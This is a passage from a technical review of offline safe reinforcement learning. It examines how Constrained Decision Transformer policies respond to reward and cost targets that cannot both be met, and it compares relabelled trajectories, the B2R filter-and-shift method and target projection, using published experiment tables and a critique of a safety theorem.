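The reward target cannot be the whole explanation, however. Xue and colleagues deleted every trajectory with a cost of 10 or less from eight datasets and then set the cost limit to 10, so every pair of targets was infeasible, however low the reward target. The Constrained Decision Transformer had an average normalized cost of 6.65, and its highest was 13.53, on PointGoal2. But on PointCircle1 its normalized cost was 0.91, which is a cost of about 9, so a policy can sometimes meet a cost limit that no trajectory in its data meets.

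Chance may partly explain the division between tasks. The simulator places obstacles randomly in each episode of the Goal and Button tasks, whereas the boundaries in Circle tasks and the speed limits in velocity tasks are fixed. In Goal and Button, a low-cost trajectory may therefore result from an easy layout as much as from careful driving, and a network trained on such trajectories may learn little about how to avoid obstacles. Liu and colleagues mention lucky starting conditions as a source of misleading trajectories, and Bai and colleagues' guarantee requires an almost deterministic environment. None of these sweeps tests the explanation directly.

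How the data are prepared could also matter. Liu and colleagues divided the plane of cost and reward into a grid and kept a fixed number of trajectories from each occupied cell, so that common combinations would not crowd out rare ones. This gives the network more varied pairs to train on. But the sweeps that disagree also use different tasks, so measuring the effect of data balance would require changing it within a single task.

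### How much the network uses its targets

A transformer combines its inputs through attention, which takes a weighted average of them. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one input leaves less for the others. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined these weights in a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. In the first attention layer, most of the weight went to past and present states and very little to the returns-to-go.

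The robot's behavior was consistent with this. For every reward target that Tanaka and colleagues tried, the return-to-go ended far below zero, so the robot earned much more than requested. They then redesigned the network so that the returns-to-go reach the action prediction by a separate route and do not compete with the states for weight. The average gap between requested and achieved return fell by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari games. This makes it more likely that the low weights were a cause of the mismatch, although the redesign also changed other parts of the network.

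Earning more reward than the target is rarely a problem, but a policy that ignored a cost target to the same degree could be dangerous. A cost-to-go input also competes for the same total weight. But weak attention to targets in general does not explain the result on PointButton1, where the reward target had a strong effect and the cost target had little. Explaining that result would require an imbalance between the two inputs, which Tanaka and colleagues could not test because they had no cost input.

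Such an imbalance could arise from the data. If reward and cost rise together in the recordings, the return-to-go roughly indicates the cost-to-go, and the network can predict most actions from the return-to-go alone. Using both inputs then lowers the training loss only slightly. An infeasible pair of targets breaks the usual link between reward and cost, and the network follows whichever input it came to rely on. This conjecture could be tested by measuring the influence of each input in networks trained on datasets where reward and cost are more or less closely linked.

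### Three ways to miss an infeasible pair

The experiments show three outcomes, which can be hard to tell apart in a table of average costs. In one, the policy gives up the cost target to pursue reward, as DT-Cost did on Drone-Run and the Constrained Decision Transformer did on the Goal and Button tasks.

In another case, the reward levels off while the cost stays within the limit. A cautious user would want this outcome, but it does not prove that the limit held the reward back. On Hopper-Velocity, Wachi and colleagues requested the best recorded reward at a cost of 20. The policy earned 0.68, on a scale where 1 is the best recorded reward, and its cost was only 12% of the limit. The same kind of policy with better-chosen targets earned 0.83, and its cost was still less than half the limit.

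A policy can also miss both targets. On Ant-Circle, the same request led to a reward of 0.47 and a cost of 2.23 times the limit. The result barely varied over five runs, so the policy missed the request consistently. On Car-Run, by contrast, Haroon and Fleming trained three policies on the same selection of trajectories, changing only the random seed, and got costs of 0, 7.0 and 11.1 against a limit of 10.

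### What an observer can see

In each of these cases, the policy gives no warning that it is giving up a target. This is true even of a policy that outputs probabilities, because they describe how likely the network is to choose each action, not how likely the episode is to meet its targets. A request for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10 produces the same kind of output as a request for 60 at the same cost, and no part of the program compares the request with the data. The user finds out that a target was missed from the episode's total reward and cost.

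Counting down the cost-to-go does not force a policy to act more carefully as the budget runs out. A network may learn to do so if low costs-to-go went with careful actions in its data, but on PointButton1 the cost target had almost no effect. Descriptions of these policies can suggest otherwise. For example, *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies a Constrained Decision Transformer to traffic signals, describes the cost-to-go as a remaining budget that the model monitors, with less disruptive signals as it approaches zero.

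The countdown is still useful to a person or a separate program that watches it. Suppose the user requests 90 reward at cost 10 and the episode ends in one of these ways:

| Outcome | Reward | Cost | Final return-to-go | Final cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward pursued at the expense of cost | 85 | 20 | 5 | −10 |
| Reward levels off within the limit | 60 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Neither target met | 50 | 25 | 40 | −15 |

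A negative cost-to-go always means that the episode has exceeded its limit, because no later step can raise it. An observer who sees this can stop the machine and prevent further cost, but only after the limit has been passed. A positive cost-to-go at the end only means that the policy did not use its whole allowance.

A large return-to-go is harder to interpret during an episode, because the reward may still come. However, an observer who knows the maximum reward per step can tell that the target is out of reach once the return-to-go exceeds what the remaining steps can earn. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with at most 1 reward per step, the requested return is 90, and the policy earns 0.6 per step. After 26 steps it has earned 15.6, which leaves a return-to-go of 74.4, but the remaining 74 steps can earn at most 74. The policy still receives the infeasible return-to-go as input, and the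 standard procedure does not lower it to an achievable value.

None of this shows whether the policy keeps its average cost within the limit. Published evaluations check this by running the policy many times in simulation. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran 20 episodes for each of three training runs. On a real machine, each episode would incur its safety cost before the average was known.

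## Teaching the policy by relabelling trajectories

A policy's response to an infeasible pair of reward and cost targets is unpredictable because no training example contains such a pair. The most direct remedy is to add examples that do. For the Constrained Decision Transformer, Liu and colleagues copied recorded trajectories, replaced the reward and cost totals in the copies with infeasible targets, and trained on both the copies and the originals. Hu and colleagues adopted the same procedure three years later.

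In the earlier example, the ideal policy had to divide zero by zero for a request of 90 at cost 10, because neither action had ever led to those totals. If the engineer adds one trajectory that takes the safe action and is labelled "90 at cost 10", the denominator becomes positive and the formula gives the safe action a probability of 1. The choice no longer depends on how the inputs are scaled. The network, the loss and the countdown stay the same, and no extra program has to run beside the policy.

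A similar idea had already worked for policies with a single target. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that raises the returns-to-go of the top 5% of trajectories by a random amount, so that each starts at or above the best recorded return. The training loss then penalizes the network for departing from the recorded actions. The method also trains more often on high-return trajectories. On nine datasets of simulated walking robots, with an expert's return as the target, the two changes together raised the average score of Emmons and colleagues' small network from 64.6 to 76.5. With only the more frequent training on high-return trajectories, performance still dropped soon after the target passed the best recorded return.

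*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. If training covers only targets the agent went on to reach, its estimates for other targets can be badly wrong, so training also has to include targets the agent can never reach.

### From an infeasible pair to a training example

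The algorithm needs the lowest and highest total cost in the dataset and a ceiling for reward targets, which the engineer chooses. It then repeats five steps as often as the engineer wants:

1. Draw a cost limit κ at random between the lowest and highest recorded cost.
2. Draw a reward target ρ at random between RF(κ), the best recorded reward at exactly that cost, and the ceiling.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most κ.
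4. Copy it, and add the same amount to every return-to-go so that the sequence starts at ρ. Do the same with the costs-to-go so that they start at κ. Leave the states and actions unchanged.
5. Append the copy to the dataset.

Suppose the first two steps produce a limit of 10 and a reward target of 90. The best of the five invented trajectories within that limit is B, which earned 60 at a cost of 5, so the algorithm adds 30 to each of its returns-to-go and 5 to each of its costs-to-go. If B earns its reward and incurs its cost at an even rate, the sequences look like this:

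| Share of episode completed | Return-to-go in B | Return-to-go in the copy | Cost-to-go in B | Cost-to-go in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 60 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9/10 | 6 | 36 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 5 |

The copy ends at 30 and 5 instead of zero. The countdown would produce the same figures if a user requested 90 at cost 10 and the policy followed B. In the earlier smoothing example, the growing mismatch between these figures and the recorded ones drew the policy away from B partway through the episode. With the copy in the data, the policy has a matching example at every step.

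Because the second step starts from RF rather than the Pareto frontier PF, the algorithm also draws some feasible pairs, such as 58 at cost 10. For this pair, it again copies B but shifts the returns-to-go by −2, so the copy ends with a return-to-go of −2. RF is undefined at costs that never occurred, so an implementation has to fill in the missing values.

### Where the priority comes from

The third step prioritizes the cost limit over reward. It considers only trajectories within the limit and picks the one with the highest reward, however low that is. To prioritize reward instead, an engineer could search for the lowest-cost trajectory that earns at least ρ. For a target reward of 90 and a target cost of 10, this is E, which has a reward of 95 and a cost of 30. Its copy would end with a return-to-go of −5 and a cost-to-go of −20. Training on such copies would teach the policy to break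 the limit, even if the rest of the method stayed the same.

The copies also teach the network when to ignore the reward target. With a cost limit of 10, requests for 70, 90 and 100 all lead to copies of B, so the actions are the same for all three. The cost limit still matters, because limits below 5 lead to copies of A and limits of 20 or more lead to copies of D (or E, at exactly 30). A network that has learned this pattern should ignore increases in the reward target beyond the frontier. This fits the reward-target sweep in the previous section, where cost stayed within the limit.

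With a single target, a transformer can sometimes disregard an excessive request without such examples. *Reliable Conditioning* attributes this to Decision Transformer receiving the return as a separate input, which lets the model give it little weight. In the paper's experiments, merging the return and the state into one input made performance fall steeply for returns beyond those in the data. But a network that happens to disregard an unusual reward target may also disregard an unusual cost limit, whereas relabelling specifies which of the two the policy should still follow.

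### Lucky trajectories

The third step is sensitive to errors in the data because it always picks an extreme. Suppose a reckless trajectory was recorded with a reward of 90 and, by luck, a cost of only 5. The algorithm would attach it to every drawn cost limit of 5 or more, except at the very top of the range, where E earns more. The policy would then learn to act recklessly when given a strict limit. The trajectory would also raise RF at a cost of 5, which changes the range of reward targets that the algorithm draws.

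Liu and colleagues use two safeguards. The first replaces the single best trajectory with one picked at random from those near it in the plane of cost and reward, with closer trajectories more likely to be picked. This also makes the copies more varied. The second, a density filter, divides the plane into a grid and deletes trajectories from cells that contain very few. It removes isolated outliers, but in their test it also removed some ordinary trajectories.

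For that test, they took the Drone-Run dataset and gave a small share of its high-cost trajectories a false total cost below the limit. They then trained a policy with each safeguard:

| Share of false trajectories | Normalized cost, sampling near the frontier | Normalized cost, density filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
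| 2% | 0.86 | 1.32 |

On the clean dataset the cost was 0.58. Sampling kept the policy within the limit throughout, while the density filter failed at 2% false trajectories, perhaps because there were then enough of them to pass it. The costs do not rise steadily with the share of false trajectories, so some of the differences are probably due to chance variation between training runs. The test also did not include a policy with neither safeguard, so it is hard to tell how much either one helped.

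For noisier data, Liu and colleagues suggest discarding any trajectory that accounts for a very large share of the copies, for example 80 out of 100. The threshold would have to be high, because a trajectory can account for many copies without being an outlier. In the invented dataset, B accounts for half of them because it is the best trajectory for every limit from 5 up to 20.

### Sampling actions instead of fixing them

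The Constrained Decision Transformer differs from a plain Decision Transformer in a second way. Instead of a single action, it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the action from that curve. The loss contains an extra term that rewards spread:

loss = − log π(a | inputs) − λ × H

Here H is the entropy of the action distribution, which is larger when the distribution is wider, and λ sets how much it counts.

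Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of random choice with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have a safety cost of 0. The third has a safety cost of 10 but never appears in the data. A network that extrapolates from the first two may predict that the third is both safe and the most rewarding. If it always takes the action it predicts is best, it incurs a cost of 10 every time. If it chooses actions in proportion to their reward, it takes the third half the time, for an average cost of 5. Random choice limits the damage from the mistaken prediction but does not correct it, and could itself do harm where a single wrong movement is dangerous.

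### What relabelling changed in experiments

Liu and colleagues trained the Constrained Decision Transformer with and without relabelled copies on five tasks. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 20 episodes per run, and is scaled as in the earlier table for DT-Cost.

| Task | Reward with copies | Reward without | Cost with copies | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 89.76 | 93.62 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
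| Car-Circle | 89.53 | 89.80 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Car-Run | 99.00 | 99.58 | 0.45 | 1.89 |
| Drone-Circle | 73.01 | 74.90 | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| Drone-Run | 63.64 | 66.93 | 0.58 | 1.53 |
| Average | 82.99 | 84.97 | 0.72 | 1.54 |

The policy exceeded the limit on every task when trained without copies, but stayed within it on all of them when copies were added. The average safety cost fell by more than half, while reward dropped by about two points. A policy that imitated only the safe trajectories was also safe, with a cost of 0.39, but its reward was only 71.04. Imitating only trajectories near the Pareto frontier, whatever their cost, gave a reward of 88.91 but an unsafe cost of 2.24. Imitating good trajectories is therefore not enough, and the network has to learn which of them belongs to which cost limit.

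The same set of experiments makes it possible to separate relabelling from the sampling of actions. Car-Run has such extreme costs for policies with a single fixed action that the last column leaves it out:

| Policy | Average cost, all five tasks | Average cost without Car-Run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action, no copies (DT-Cost) | 4.42 | 2.57 |
| Fixed action, copies | 4.55 | 1.30 |
| Sampled action, no copies | 1.54 | 1.45 |
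| Sampled action, copies | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On the four remaining tasks, relabelling roughly halved the cost for both kinds of policy, but only the combination brought the average within the limit. On Car-Run, the policy with a fixed action was far above the limit with or without copies. Removing the entropy term raised the average cost over all five tasks only from 0.72 to 0.74, although it pushed Car-Circle slightly over the limit.

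Hu and colleagues tested relabelling again in 2026 on two other tasks. In HopperVelocity, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In harddense, a car drives on a difficult road in dense traffic. Their policy is also a transformer, but it learns to predict a single action. They tried relabelling with and without critics, which are learned estimates of future reward and cost. Rewards here are on a scale from 0 to 1:

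| Policy | HopperVelocity reward | HopperVelocity cost | harddense reward | harddense cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 0.04 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| With copies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| With critics | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| With critics and copies | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

On HopperVelocity, copies alone turned an unsafe, nearly useless policy into a safe and moderately successful one. Reward rose along with safety, whereas in the earlier experiments it fell slightly. The plain transformer had missed both targets on this task, so a clear example of good behavior could improve both. On harddense, the cost fell by only 0.06, which is within the variation between training runs.

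Copies made less difference on HopperVelocity when critics were present. They lowered the cost by 0.11, compared with 0.84 without critics, and raised the reward by 0.22, compared with 0.50. The gain in reward was still substantial. On harddense, copies lowered the cost by 0.12 with critics, twice as much as without them. So relabelling still helped on both tasks when critics were present. Hu and colleagues chose these tasks partly because their full method outperformed other methods on them by a wide margin, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

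Neither set of experiments includes a Goal or Button task, where the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded its cost limits despite relabelling. If many of the low-cost trajectories in those tasks come from easy obstacle layouts, a density filter will not remove them, and copying their actions in a harder layout will not reproduce their low cost.

### False totals and a modest goal

The copies can be used for training even though they are false as records, because the network takes the totals as inputs and only has to predict actions. B never earned 90, and the copy's return-to-go is 30 too high at every step, but B's actions are still a sensible response to the request.

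With false labels, however, the policy's inputs no longer indicate what will happen. In the planning agents of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an added target can teach the agent that the target is out of reach. A relabelled copy teaches a policy only what to do, so the policy's output doesn't show the user that the reward will be 30 short. The copies also don't provide the joint coverage that Bai and colleagues need for their guarantee, because the recorded behavior never produced a reward of 90 at a cost of 10.

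A more serious objection is that relabelling trains the policy to match only the best recorded safe trajectory. In the stitching example from the first section, a policy could meet the request for a reward of 90 at cost 10 by switching from E to A at a shared state. But every copy labelled with this request takes B's actions from the first step, so the policy learns to get a reward of only 60.

One argument for relabelling is that B was recorded from beginning to end, while no policy has yet tried the combined route. If the request is impossible, B may be the best available answer. A cautious designer may also prefer a shortfall of 30 in reward to an untested route. Hu and colleagues try to avoid this choice by keeping the copies and using critics to search for better combinations.

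### Requests and states without copies

The policy can learn from the copies only about requests that the algorithm draws. The algorithm never draws a reward target above the engineer's ceiling or a cost limit below the lowest cost in the recordings. Raising the ceiling is easy, but a cost limit below that minimum leaves the third step with no trajectory to copy. This happened in the deletion experiment of Xue and colleagues, where no recorded trajectory was safe enough for the limit they set.

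The copies also leave gaps within an episode, because each follows a single trajectory from start to finish. If chance carries the agent from B into a state that only D visited, the remaining targets may be infeasible there, and no copy of B covers that state. *Brain-Inspired Planning* describes a similar limitation, that relabelling by trajectory teaches little about distant targets when the trajectories are short. The third step excludes trajectories that exceed the cost limit, so the copies never include a cost-to-go below zero. They therefore don't teach the policy what to do once it has exceeded the limit.

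The number of possible requests grows quickly when a task has several safety limits. If ten values are enough to cover each target or limit, one reward target and one cost limit make 100 combinations, but one reward target and three cost limits make 10,000. Ni and colleagues tested a Constrained Decision Transformer with combinations of limits outside those seen in training and found severe violations. They describe its training only as imitation with an entropy term, so the violations may show how much relabelling would have to correct rather than that relabelling failed. Liu and colleagues list badly chosen targets among the problems that can still impair their method.

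### How many copies to add

Adding more copies improves coverage but can distort the policy's response to feasible requests. To illustrate the trade-off with the earlier smoothing calculation, we start with a dataset of two recordings of B and one each of D and E, set both smoothing widths to 10, and add copies of B labelled "90 at cost 10". The last column is for the feasible request for 85 at cost 20. D meets this request exactly, so the risky action is the correct response.

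| Copies of B | Chance of the safe action for 90 at cost 10 | Chance of the risky action for 85 at cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 98% |
| 1 | 61% | 71% |
| 10 | 94% | 20% |

Ten copies nearly correct the policy's response to the infeasible request, but they also make the policy less likely to choose D when D is the right answer. A full run of the algorithm would reduce this effect by adding copies of D for limits of 20 and above. In this example, the distortion lowers reward but not safety, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments the loss of reward was small, at most about four points on any task.

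Relabelling also leaves most safe trajectories with their recorded costs, because it copies only those at or near the frontier. Su and colleagues object that few recorded trajectories have a cost close to the limit the user will request, so the network has few examples to learn from at that limit. They instead propose shifting the cost labels of every safe trajectory and leaving the rewards unchanged.

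## Treating the cost figure as a limit instead of a target

Relabelling teaches the policy how to respond to requests that the data cannot satisfy. Su and colleagues have a more basic objection to training the policy to match the cost figure at all. In the constrained problem, cost determines which policies are acceptable and reward ranks the acceptable ones. Earning 55 when the user wanted 60 is slightly disappointing, but incurring a cost of 15 under a limit of 10 makes a policy unacceptable, whatever it earned. A return-conditioned policy loses this distinction because it receives both figures in the same form and learns to reproduce both.

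Su and colleagues call this the "symmetry fallacy" and trace two difficulties to it. The user has to choose compatible reward and cost targets, usually without knowing what trade-off the data offer. Using the limit itself as the cost target also gives poor results, because the data contain few recordings near it. In a simplified driving task with a penalty for speeds above 10, a policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one also trained on slower driving stayed safely below it.

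Bai and colleagues share the diagnosis. The second difficulty also appears in *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), a study of simulated fluids and fusion plasma. When steering smoke around a danger zone, a Constrained Decision Transformer broke the safety limit in 30% of test runs. The study attributes this to training data with a wide range of costs, while the desired cost lay in a narrow range.

However, the symmetry explains only some of the conflicts between targets. Treating the cost of 10 as a limit makes the reward target of 58 feasible, but not the target of 90.

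### Filtering and shifting

The method, called Boundary-to-Region or B2R, needs the cost limit κ before training. It has four steps:

1. Delete every trajectory whose total cost exceeds κ.
2. Add κ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go of each remaining trajectory τ, so that all the sequences start at κ. Leave the states, actions and returns-to-go unchanged.
3. Encode the position of each input with rotary embeddings. These rotate the network's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that comparisons between inputs reflect how many steps apart they are.
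4. Train the transformer to imitate the recorded actions.

At a limit of 10, the first step deletes D and E. The second step adds 10 to the costs-to-go of A, 5 to those of B and 0 to those of C.

A recorded cost-to-go is the trajectory's total cost minus the cost incurred so far. The shift replaces the total with κ, so the label becomes κ minus the cost incurred so far, which is the same as the countdown used when the policy runs. The label is now an allowance for future cost instead of a forecast of it, which removes the ambiguity in SaFormer's description.

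In a deterministic environment, an agent could switch safely between trajectories if it only copied examples that exactly matched its current state and remaining cost allowance, because the rest of each such example stays within that allowance. This is an ideal case, since a real network also learns from near matches.

The relabelling of Liu and colleagues changes the reward labels too. Suppose the user requests 90 at cost 10 and the policy follows B at an even rate. Each cell gives the return-to-go and then the cost-to-go:

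| Share of episode completed | Countdown in use | B after the B2R shift | B as a relabelled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 10 | 60, 10 | 90, 10 |
| 1/2 | 60, 7.5 | 30, 7.5 | 60, 7.5 |
| 9/10 | 36, 5.5 | 6, 5.5 | 36, 5.5 |

The relabelled copy matches the countdown in both reward and cost. The B2R example matches in cost but is still 30 short in reward, so B2R gives the network no example of an excessive reward target. However, B2R uses every safe trajectory, not only those near the frontier.

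### How much the safety theorem assumes

Su and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for B2R. It compares the cost that the policy incurs with a planned cost, the total of the costs predicted for its actions. Two assumptions carry most of the weight:

- The average size of the prediction error at each step is at most σ.
- The planned cost is at most κ − δ/2, where the margin δ is larger than σH, the error that could build up over H steps.

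If no step can cost more than c_max, the theorem states that

P(cost ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2H c_max²))

and that the expected cost is at most κ − (δ − σH).

The printed proof does not establish this. It allows the accumulated error to reach δ, but the assumption leaves a margin of only δ/2 between the planned cost and the limit κ. With κ = 10 and δ = 4, the planned cost may be 8 and the error 4, for a total of 12. In general, the proof bounds the cost by κ + δ/2. Assuming a planned cost of at most κ − δ would fix both statements.

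Even then, the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If the plan stays below the limit by a margin and the errors stay within the margin, the cost stays below the limit. The proof adds only a standard estimate of how likely random errors are to accumulate. That estimate doesn't depend on filtering or shifting, so the theorem would hold for any policy that met the assumptions. The filter doesn't create the margin either, since it keeps trajectories like C, whose cost equals the limit. The network outputs actions, not costs, so a user cannot read σ or the planned cost from it.

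The guarantee can also be weak. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a limit of 10 and σ = 0.02, the largest margin allowed under the repaired assumption is 10, which means a planned cost of zero. Even with that margin, the theorem guarantees only a 27% probability of a safe episode, which approaches 39% as σ approaches zero.

Su and colleagues note that unfamiliar states or an overly optimistic plan can violate the assumptions. An excessive reward target could plausibly cause either.

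A second theorem states that the best reward under B2R is at least as high as the best reward from training only on trajectories with costs near the limit. The theorem compares the best trajectories in two sets, one of which contains the other. It does not show that the trained policy earns that reward.

### Removing one part at a time

Su and colleagues removed each part of the method separately on nine tasks. Without the shift, cost rose on nearly all of the tasks and often exceeded the limit, as on BallRun and CarCircle, while reward stayed the same. The policy was still learning only from safe trajectories, so deleting the unsafe ones is not enough to keep cost within the limit.

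Without the filter, cost also rose and varied more between training runs, although reward improved slightly on some tasks. The shift would do harm here by subtracting 10 from D's costs-to-go. They would then run from 10 to −10, and the network would learn from D how to exceed a limit of 10.

Replacing B2R's rotary embeddings with standard position encoding raised cost and lowered reward on CarCircle, HopperVelocity and a driving task called easymean. Rotary embeddings have little to do with how reward and cost differ, so some of B2R's advantage over older policies may come from a better network.

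Su and colleagues also tried three other ways of making every cost sequence start at the limit. They multiplied the costs-to-go by a constant, spread the unused allowance evenly over the episode, or assigned it to random steps. The plain shift gave the best overall balance of reward and cost, and it is the only one of the four that reproduces the countdown. Halfway through B, the countdown and the shifted label are both 7.5, while multiplying or spreading gives 5. Multiplying also fails for a trajectory like A, because it requires dividing by a total cost of zero. But random assignment did surprisingly well, and all four versions beat training without realignment, so matching the countdown exactly may not matter much.

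### A stricter limit and fewer safe trajectories

A simpler way to gain safety would be to give an existing policy a stricter cost target. Su and colleagues tested this on four tasks by giving a Constrained Decision Transformer targets of 70% to 100% of the true limit. Each cell gives normalized reward and then normalized cost:

| Task | Target at 70% of the limit | Target at the limit | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|
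| AntVelocity | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.42 |
| CarCircle | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.72, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| mediummean | 0.86, 1.85 | 0.81, 1.92 | 0.88, 0.63 |
| harddense | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.58 |

Results on two tasks support their conclusion that B2R's advantage is more than a safety margin. On mediummean, no stricter target made the older policy safe, and on harddense, B2R earned about twice as much reward. On AntVelocity and CarCircle, however, a stricter target for the older policy worked about as well as B2R.

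The mediummean result is puzzling because the Constrained Decision Transformer was safe on this task in the same paper's main results, with a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.75. A higher reward target in the second test could explain why both figures rose so much, but so could other differences between the runs.

B2R depends on having enough safe trajectories. To see how many it needs, Su and colleagues trained it on random shares of the safe data, with a cost limit of 10. These are the normalized costs:

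| Task | 5% of safe data | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| easysparse | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| mediummean | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The paper describes the decline as graceful, which is fair for the two Circle tasks, where 20% of the data was enough for safety. On mediummean, however, the policy was safe with 5% of the data and far above the cost limit with 20%, so with scarce data the outcome may depend on which trajectories remain.

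### The reward target is still open

Hu and colleagues complain that choosing the two targets for earlier policies took extensive trial and error. B2R settles the cost target but leaves the reward target to the user. Su and colleagues list the reward target as an input to the finished policy but give no value or rule for choosing it. The instructions published with their code set a cost limit for training but also give no reward target. Yet Su and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic reward target can push a policy into situations that the data do not cover.

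According to Wachi and colleagues, users of the Constrained Decision Transformer typically request the highest return in the whole dataset. In the example, that is E's 95, and a B2R request for that return at cost 10 would be infeasible.

B2R treats the cost figure as a limit but still treats the reward figure as a target to match. A user who requests a reward of 40 with a cost limit of 10 therefore gets A's behavior, although B earns more reward within the same limit.

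For a request of 90 at cost 10, the formula for the ideal policy still gives zero divided by zero, because none of A, B and C earned 90. But the network now has less unsafe behavior to draw on. In the earlier smoothing calculation, suppose A, B and C begin with different actions and occur equally often. All three now start with a cost-to-go of 10, so their cost gaps are zero and the cost width no longer matters. With a reward width of 10, the policy takes B's first action 84% of the time, C's 16% and A's almost never. Rescaling the cost figures can no longer change which target takes priority, and the policy misses the reward target instead of the cost limit. Haroon and Fleming saw this change on CarGoal1 when they retrained a Constrained Decision Transformer on mostly safe trajectories.

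This is a good reason to expect fewer violations, but a network can produce actions that no trajectory contains. Suppose faster driving earned more reward in every safe trajectory. Requesting even more reward could then make the network output a speed above the limit, and the remaining examples would include none in which such a speed incurs a safety cost.

Violations can occur even without a reward target. In *From Uncertain to Safe*, restricting plain imitation to safe trajectories reduced the share of unsafe runs on three tasks from 38% to 14%, 88% to 8% and 42% to 4%. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of imitation exceeded the limit on seven of 38 tasks, and B2R exceeded it on three. They attribute B2R's three failures to the data, where high reward came with high cost and there were too few examples of precise, safe control.

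The reward target may have contributed. On AntCircle, imitating the safe trajectories gave a normalized cost of 0.96, compared with 1.36 for B2R. On CarCircle1, the costs were 1.38 and 2.14. But B2R had the lower cost on CarCircle2, and the two methods differ in more than the reward target. Training B2R once and varying only the reward target would test this directly, but Su and colleagues did not report doing so.

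### Lost data and a fixed limit

The filter deletes whole trajectories, including their harmless parts. In the stitching example, B2R deletes E, including the first half of the route that earns 90 at a cost of 5. It also loses any examples of how to act in states that appear only in D and E.

Bai and colleagues warn that filtering can reduce coverage and make a policy too cautious. The loss can be large for plain imitation. In the smoke task in *From Uncertain to Safe*, 71% of the smoke reached its destination when the policy was trained on all the data, but only 25% did when it was trained on safe trajectories alone.

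Bai and colleagues instead keep every trajectory and multiply its part of the training loss by a weight:

W(τ) = exp(a × R(τ)) × sigmoid(g × (c_lim − C(τ)))

The constants a and g set how strongly reward and cost affect the weight, and the sigmoid falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the cost passes a reference value c_lim. With c_lim = 10, a = 0.05 and g = 0.5, B gets a weight of about 19 and D a weight of about 0.5. D therefore has little influence but remains available for a user who later allows a cost of 20. The drawback is that some unsafe behavior remains in the data.

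The basic form of B2R must be retrained to serve that user, and Liu and colleagues designed the Constrained Decision Transformer to avoid such retraining. To let users choose the limit after training, Su and colleagues filtered and shifted the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merged the results and trained a single policy. On three tasks, this policy earned about as much reward as policies trained for one limit each. Its cost was higher in six of the nine comparisons, but it exceeded the limit only once, on easysparse at a limit of 20, where the policy trained for that limit also exceeded it.

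However, merging the datasets brings back the original problem with infeasible pairs. If the invented data cover limits of 10 and 20, D returns with the label "85 at cost 20". Suppose a smoothed policy counts each labelled trajectory once and receives a request for 90 at cost 10. With both widths at 10, it takes D's action about 96% of the time, but with the cost width reduced to 2, it almost never does. The scale of the cost figures again determines whether the policy gives up reward or safety.

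## Replacing an infeasible request with a feasible one

Relabelling and B2R change the policy's training examples, but the policy still receives the user's request unaltered. Another method, called projection, leaves the policy unchanged and uses a separate program to replace an infeasible pair of targets with a feasible one before the policy acts.

The argument for projection is that a network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. If the program gives the network only pairs that some trajectory reached, the formula for the ideal policy never becomes zero divided by zero, and the scaling of the inputs matters much less. Xue and colleagues point out that the return-to-go is an input to the network along with the state, so an unfamiliar return-to-go can cause errors just as an unfamiliar state can. Projection also works with a policy that someone else has trained.

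### The nearest feasible pair

Projection usually means moving to the nearest permitted point. For the request of 90 at cost 10, the nearest of the five invented trajectories depends on how heavily the distance counts cost:

| Trajectory | Reward gap | Cost gap | Distance with equal weights | Distance with cost × 3.5 | Distance with cost × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 70.7 |
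| B | 30 | 5 | 30.4 | 34.7 | 39.1 |
| C | 35 | 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 11.2 | 35.4 | 50.2 |
| E | 5 | 20 | 20.6 | 70.2 | 100.1 |

With equal weights, the nearest trajectory is D, whose cost of 20 is twice the limit. Multiplying the cost gap by 5 makes C the nearest, although B earns more at a lower cost. B is nearest only if the multiplier is between about 3.4 and 3.6. The distance treats the limit of 10 as a total to match, so it wrongly counts B's cost of 5 as an error, and changing the weight does not fix this.

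The solution is to hold the limit fixed and lower only the reward target:

new reward target = min(ρ, PF(κ))

PF(10) is 60, so the program replaces a request for 90 with 60 and leaves a feasible request for 58 unchanged. When it replaces the 90, it can pass on either 60 at cost 10 or 60 at cost 5. The second is safer for a policy that matches recorded totals, because B achieved exactly those totals.

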